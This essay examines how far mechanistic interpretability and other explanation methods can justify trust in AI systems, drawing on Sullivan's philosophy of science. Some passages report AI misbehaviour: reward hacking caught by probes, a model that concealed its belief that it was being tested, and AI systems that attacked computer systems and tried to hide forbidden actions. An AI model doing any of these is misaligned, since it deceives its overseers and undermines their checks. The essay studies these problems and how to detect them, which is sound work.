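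Even careful researchers mislabel features. When Ameisen and colleagues studied arithmetic, they could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had made numerous mistakes when labeling features from example texts alone. For instance, they had labeled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect the problem to be worse for features related to refusing requests, which can't be checked as completely.

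The label "deception" is even harder to justify. A feature that responds to stories about liars may represent the topic of lying, or the possibility that the user is lying, but play no role in the model's own dishonesty. To justify the label in the sense that matters for safety, researchers would need to show that the feature is active when the model misleads someone but not when it merely discusses lying, and that the feature affects whether the model misleads. Williams and colleagues add the philosophical problem of saying what deception is and whether language models have the mental states it requires.

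Some uses of interpretability findings don't require researchers to understand the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score by cheating at its task. Goodfire built probes, simple detectors that read the model's activations, to catch reward hacking as it happens. A monitor can work well with a signal that only accompanies cheating, as long as the two keep occurring together. However, a detector's accuracy cannot establish the title's stronger claim that models know when they are reward hacking.

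Newer tools produce the labels themselves. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle succeed with descriptions that mislead people. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which, on their reading, the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. This is among the best evidence that interpretability can find something important that a model's written answers leave out, and much of its strength comes from the independent checks.

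Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report progress on another readout tool, the J++ lens, which lists concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. It recovers the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, partly by filtering out spurious words. An unfiltered readout can contain concepts the model is not using.

### From one prompt to general behaviour

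The Dallas result concerns only one sentence. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" and say they cannot guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. In their best-known case, Haiku picked a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they cannot tell whether the model did not plan in the other poems or their tool missed the planning.

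A feature's name can also make the feature sound more general than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts. They have also tried to read general circuits directly from the connections between features. This worked for addition, but they mostly found the connections hard to understand.

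There is some evidence that findings carry over from one model to another. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that small and large models tend to use the same algorithms, carried out by the same types of components, even though the size of a circuit can fluctuate a lot during training. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organizations have also replicated and extended the attribution graph work. Neither result shows that a circuit found on a few prompts explains what a model does on unusual ones.

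Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook set the highest standard for understanding a model. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), they argue that safety requires a functional understanding of how a trained system works as a whole, which explaining it piece by piece does not provide. They recommend mechanistic interpretability for gaining this understanding, if researchers coordinate many methods as biologists do. Attribution graphs for single prompts fall far short of that understanding. On Sullivan's approach, the standard depends on the question, so she could accept a partial explanation when the aim is to find one fault. But whether a model is safe depends on everything it might do, so Kästner and Crook seem right about that question.

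### From a model's internals to facts about nature

A correct account of how a scientific model works still leaves open Sullivan's original question of whether the model helps us understand the phenomenon. Suppose researchers found a circuit in Deep Patient that counted a patient's diabetes tests, and confirmed by intervention that it drove the model's diabetes predictions. They would understand why the model made those predictions, but the circuit would not explain why people develop diabetes.

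Existing knowledge of nature can also help to check the interpretation. The LessWrong post *Mechanistic Interpretability of Biological Foundation Models* recommends studying models trained on biological data because researchers can compare what they find inside with established biology. Its author reports that such models learn real biological structure. The author also found a bias in activation patching, a common intervention that copies activations from one run of a model into another. Because the effects of components do not simply add up, ranking components by their separate effects can mislead. Agreement with known biology supports a method, but a surprising feature that the method finds is still only a hypothesis about nature.

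### Is there an explanation inside the network to find?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic than Sullivan's framework requires. They hold that a network that generalizes to new cases contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour, consisting of its computations over the representations it has learned. They think researchers can extract this explanation, and so need not invent a plausible story afterwards. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, over some range of inputs. This is stricter than requiring only the same final outputs.

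The definition gives researchers a clear target, but work on attribution graphs suggests that it is too weak. With its error terms, the local replacement model matches every activation on its prompt perfectly, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may use different mechanisms, which show up when the two models respond differently to perturbations. Leaving the error terms out of the explanation and testing many inputs would help, but Ameisen and colleagues say that even a transcoder with no errors on its training data might have learned a different function. The definition should probably also require a match under intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their programme depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. Méloux's results suggest that even if each network has only one real explanation, current tests may be unable to identify it.

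Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt the conjecture in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that language models are complex systems like the weather, and that meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracing molecules. They think it unlikely that anyone could compress a model's behaviour into a paragraph when its weights can take up terabytes. Any compression would lose the edge cases, where the dangers often lie. They call the returns on more than a decade of research "roughly nonexistent", and note that Google DeepMind found sparse autoencoders worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. They prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can identify and adjust without tracing circuits.

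Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels, so looking for them does not require starting with the smallest parts. Sullivan's work also suggests an answer to the compression argument. An explanation of one behaviour can, like the ideal gas law, leave out whatever makes no difference to that behaviour, so it does not have to summarize the whole model.

Neither reply refutes the point about edge cases. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. This is the kind of unusual, safety-relevant input that Hendrycks and Hiscott had in mind. Their verdict on the track record is less convincing after the 2026 audit results. But those results came from reading a model's activations at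 a fairly high level, which is closer to the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to a complete wiring diagram.

### What the leading teams now aim for

The leading teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well.

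Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly focused on a long-term agenda "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". It now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That includes detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

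Lindsey presents the change of priorities mainly as a response to urgent needs, and it doesn't show that full understanding is impossible. In Sullivan's framework, the change gives the explanations a different purpose, so they need different evidence. A monitor has to flag problems reliably on the kinds of input it will receive. An investigation of a single incident needs a how-actually explanation, including evidence that the model would have acted differently without the suspected cause. Researchers could do both well and still be unable to explain most of what the model does.

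## Do explanations make an AI system trustworthy?

An explanation can persuade people to trust an AI system without changing the system. A company can measure people's trust with a survey, but whether the system deserves that trust depends on how well it does a particular job and how much harm its mistakes would do. A good explanation raises or lowers people's trust so that it is closer to what the system deserves.

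Sullivan (2022) argues in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* that non-epistemic (social, ethical and practical) values partly determine how much a model's opacity matters. These values affect when scientists accept a model as good enough, what people want an explanation to do, and how much someone must know to count as understanding.

### When is the evidence good enough?

The more harm a false claim would do, the more evidence scientists should want before they accept it. Sullivan applies this argument from inductive risk to the evidence connecting a model with its target.

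Her main case is the pneumonia network from her reply to Shech and Tamir. Medical researchers wanted to identify low-risk patients who could recover at home, but their data came from hospital patients. They had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would be at similarly low risk at home. This assumption was dangerous for people with asthma, who did well only because hospitals put them straight into intensive care.

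The researchers found the asthma pattern in a second model, made of readable rules and trained on the same data. They inferred that the network had probably learned the pattern too, and they did not deploy the network. As far as Sullivan knows, nobody applied explanation methods to the network itself.

This supports Rudin's case for readable models, but reading the rule was not enough. "Asthma lowers the risk of death" was true of the hospital's patients, and someone had to know about the intensive care those with asthma received to see why the rule was a bad guide to sending people home. A perfectly faithful explanation of the network would have required the same outside knowledge. It could have shown that the network did not deserve trust, but it could not have made it safe.

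Stakes also affect which data researchers should accept. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan discusses an analysis of racial bias in US police stops that used records of each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The analysts thought this might introduce errors, and suggested that a third party could judge the driver's race from their license photo instead. If the analysis wrongly found no bias, police forces would miss reforms they needed. Sullivan argues that choosing whose perception counts as correct is partly a social and political decision. That seems right about racial categories in general, but here the research question may largely determine the choice. An officer who discriminates acts on the race they perceive, so their honest perception may be the right thing to record when trying to detect discrimination.

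Defenders of value-free science would object to the whole argument. They think values may guide what scientists study but not what they infer from the evidence. On their view, the pneumonia researchers should report how likely the model is to be wrong about home care and let the hospital weigh the risk of deaths against the beds saved. Sullivan assumes, without arguing for it, that critics of this view have already succeeded. Brown gives her some support by reporting a near consensus that science cannot and should not be free of values. The pneumonia case is also a problem for the defenders, because the mistaken assumption about home care came in before the network produced any probabilities, so an honest report of those probabilities would not have warned the hospital.

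### What is the explanation for?

Amazon shows shoppers extra products with short notes such as "because people who bought this product also bought this other one". Amazon can test different notes on different shoppers, asking how much they trust the site if it wants to increase trust, or counting purchases if it wants to sell more. Neither test examines the recommendation model, so the most effective note need not be faithful to how the model works. Sullivan concludes that a model's opacity doesn't prevent explanation when the purpose is to persuade people or give an impression of trustworthiness. The same notes explain very little if the purpose is for shoppers to understand the algorithm.

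A study in which people report more trust in an AI system after reading an explanation gives no evidence that the system deserves that trust. A better test would include cases where the AI is wrong, so that researchers could check whether the explanation helps people reject the bad advice while still accepting the good advice.

Even people who want the truth need different explanations for different decisions. Sullivan compares COMPAS, the tool that predicts rearrest, with HRisk+, an imaginary medical model that predicts cancer. In her comparison, both are opaque, kept secret by the companies that own them, and use a person's zip code. Living in a certain zip code raises the chance of arrest because of how the police work there, and raises the risk of cancer because the area is an old toxic waste site.

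A doctor can reasonably tell a patient, "People in your area get this cancer more often, so we want to screen you." If a judge refuses parole because people in the prisoner's area reoffend more often, the statistic may be true, but the prisoner can reply that what matters is what they personally would do. A doctor might well consider what worked for a patient's identical twin, but a judge should not sentence someone for what their twin did.

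Sullivan allows the judge to use the zip code as evidence. But the explanation also has to connect the statistics to something about this prisoner, and to norms of fairness. People therefore need to know more about how COMPAS works, including whether it relies on proxies for race. US judges may not use race in sentencing. In medicine, some people argue that race is a useful predictor, though others disagree.

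The contrast may depend more on what each decision does to the person than on whether the field is medicine or law. HRisk+ is used to offer people extra screening or a place in a trial. If a hospital used it to refuse treatment, a patient could object in much the same way as the prisoner.

### Do higher stakes make understanding harder?

Sullivan also makes the more disputable claim that the stakes affect whether someone understands at all. She measures understanding by how many questions a person can answer about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who knows only that faulty wiring burned down a house can answer few such questions. A fire marshal investigating the fire should also know, for instance, why the wiring was faulty.

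She then considers recommendation systems that use collaborative filtering, which groups similar users together. On a news site, "users like you also enjoyed this article" is enough for a reader to understand why they see an article. Users of a site that recommends doctors have to be able to answer more questions about how the algorithm works, because a bad choice could be fatal.

Personal circumstances can have the same effect. In another of Sullivan's examples, Zoe and Thijs use a housing site that explains its listings with the phrase "users like you". Thijs has at least six months to find an apartment and doesn't belong to a group that such systems often treat unfairly. Zoe needs an apartment quickly and knows that these systems can filter by race or nationality. Sullivan holds that Zoe needs to know more than Thijs does to understand the site's recommendations.

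The example changes both Zoe's question and the urgency of her situation. She is asking specifically whether her nationality affected what she sees, and the phrase would not answer that question for anyone, which is enough to explain why it does not satisfy her. Urgency alone is a less convincing explanation. If it could reduce her understanding, she would understand the same recommendations better once she found an apartment, without having learned anything.

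A rival account says that stakes change what people should do, not what they understand. Leary, in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, argues similarly that practical considerations can count for or against holding a belief without changing how much evidence it needs. The argument is about belief, but it extends easily to understanding. On the rival account, Zoe understands her recommendations as well as Thijs understands his, but she has more reason to investigate before relying on them.

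On either account, people should check more carefully when mistakes would do more harm. But on Sullivan's account, researchers' claim to understand a model could be true of a laboratory prototype and become false when a hospital adopts the same model. On the rival account, the claim would stay true but might not be a good enough reason to use the model on patients. The second description seems more natural, because the researchers' knowledge hasn't changed. Sullivan has since returned to the subject in *Value encroachment on scientific understanding and discovery*, which the University of Edinburgh lists as forthcoming in 2025.

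### Useful advice can be a poor explanation

Someone denied a bank loan may care less about the bank's model than about how to get the loan. Recourse is advice on what a person can change to reverse a decision. It usually takes the form of a counterfactual explanation, limited to changes the person could make. Its supporters value it because it helps people plan their lives.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that explanations should aim first at understanding. They imagine a bank that rejects a 65-year-old applicant. The bank would have approved someone 5 to 10 years younger. It would also have approved this applicant with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more annual income. Age had the most weight in the decision, so the first explanation gives the main reason, which might be grounds for a legal challenge, but the applicant can't change their age. The second gives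 the applicant something to do but hides the main reason.

Recourse can also shift responsibility onto the wrong person. In another of their examples, fire spreads through an apartment building because the developer used flammable materials that broke safety rules. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed fountains there. The tenants could act on this in their next apartment, but it would be an absurd explanation of the fire. Advice to a rejected borrower similarly assumes that the bank's model is fair. It can also assume a lot about the borrower, such as that a teacher could become an engineer or that donations to a church would be easy to cut.

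The young loan applicant discussed earlier shows that someone can have advice without understanding, or the reverse. The lender rejects anyone with debt above 40,000 and anyone younger than 25 with income below 30,000.

| Change | Debt | Income | Age | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 28 | 22 | Rejected |
| Pay off 20 | 30 | 28 | 22 | Rejected |
| Pay off 10, earn 2 more | 40 | 30 | 22 | Approved |
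| Pay off 10, wait three years | 40 | 28 | 25 | Approved |

"Rejected because of debt" is true, but an applicant who responds by cutting their debt to 30 is rejected again. "Owe 10 less and earn 2 more" works, but it does not show that the income requirement applies only to people under 25. The last row would show that age matters, which might lead to a complaint. Both successful changes involve two features, so a preference for short explanations does not favour either one, and the lender can choose whichever suits it.

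Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this kind of selection explanation hacking and compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust their data collection or comparisons until a result looks statistically significant. A complex model can have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, and a company can search them for those that hide bias. It can also give incompatible counterfactuals to different people. Every statement the company gives may be true, so checking them one at a time would not expose the problem.

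Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend that developers register in advance their assumptions and their method for choosing counterfactuals, so that auditors can inspect them. They also recommend that companies then keep to that method even when a user dislikes the result. They would still let companies offer recourse, but as a recommendation alongside an explanation of the main reasons.

Their proposal depends on separating the core reasons for a decision from minor ones. When a ripe apple falls, for example, its weakened stem and the Earth's gravity are core reasons, while the moon's pull is minor. They admit that they have no method for doing this with AI decisions, and that counterfactual methods may be unsuitable. In the loan case, for instance, either of the applicant's two grounds for rejection would have been enough alone, so neither is obviously the core reason. Choosing the counterfactual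 closest to the applicant would require deciding how many years of age equal 2,000 of income, and there is no agreed way to do that.

### What higher stakes would ask of AI developers

The same reasoning applies to companies that use interpretability in safety assessments, although the papers above do not discuss them. Sullivan holds that when the stakes are higher, an explanation needs stricter checks that it is faithful to the model, as well as better outside evidence. If a more reliable interpretability method needs much more computing power, she thinks researchers should still use it in high-stakes cases.

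The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release is a good test of whether explanations make an AI system trustworthy. The tool produced evidence that the model had unspoken beliefs about being tested. This lowered the trust that people should place in other evidence, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. The claim that the model had these beliefs is fairly modest, because it concerns only particular cases.

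A company that wanted to use the same tool to show that a model is safe would need much more evidence. It would need to know how often the tool misses such beliefs, perhaps by training models to have them and checking whether auditors who were not told about them could find them. It would also need to show that the beliefs affect behaviour and that the results hold for the situations the model will meet after release.

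Companies could also select their evidence. Interpretability researchers choose among many prompts, features and interventions. This creates a risk similar to explanation hacking, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think is probably unique to counterfactual methods because other methods do not search among so many possible explanations. A company that published only its reassuring results could mislead people without publishing anything false. Registration would help here too. Before an audit, the company could state which tools it will use, on which inputs, and what result would delay the release.

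### Could tested reliability replace explanation?

Some philosophers think a system's reliability can justify trusting it, even if nobody can see how it works. Sullivan cites Durán and Formanek (2018), who call their view computational reliabilism, and she allows that opacity might matter less when people use a model in some high-stakes settings. She sets that question aside because her argument is about explanation and understanding, not deployment. She also co-authored *Reliability and Machine Learning* (2024).

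Her concession matters a great deal here because the claim that explanations make AI trustworthy is usually about deployment. If a melanoma classifier performed well in careful trials on the kinds of patients it would serve, a hospital could have good reason to use it without an explanation of each diagnosis. An explanation might still help doctors notice individual mistakes, but the trials would be the main reason to trust the classifier.

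The pneumonia network was accurate but would still have endangered people with asthma, which seems to refute this view. A defender of reliability can answer that nobody had tested it on the right task. It was accurate about patients in hospital, but the question was who could safely go home. Testing that directly would have meant sending people with asthma home to see how many died. When a direct test is too dangerous, an explanation that exposes a bad assumption can be more useful than further accuracy figures.

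Similarly, developers of advanced AI systems can't safely test every way in which a model might cause serious harm, and good results are harder to interpret if the model can recognize when it is being tested. Evidence from inside the model is therefore most useful where behavioural tests are weakest, provided developers have measured how reliable the interpretability tool is.

A reliable system can also fail to give people the reasons they are owed. Even if COMPAS predicted rearrest very accurately, a prisoner could demand that the reason for losing their freedom be about them and not their neighbours.
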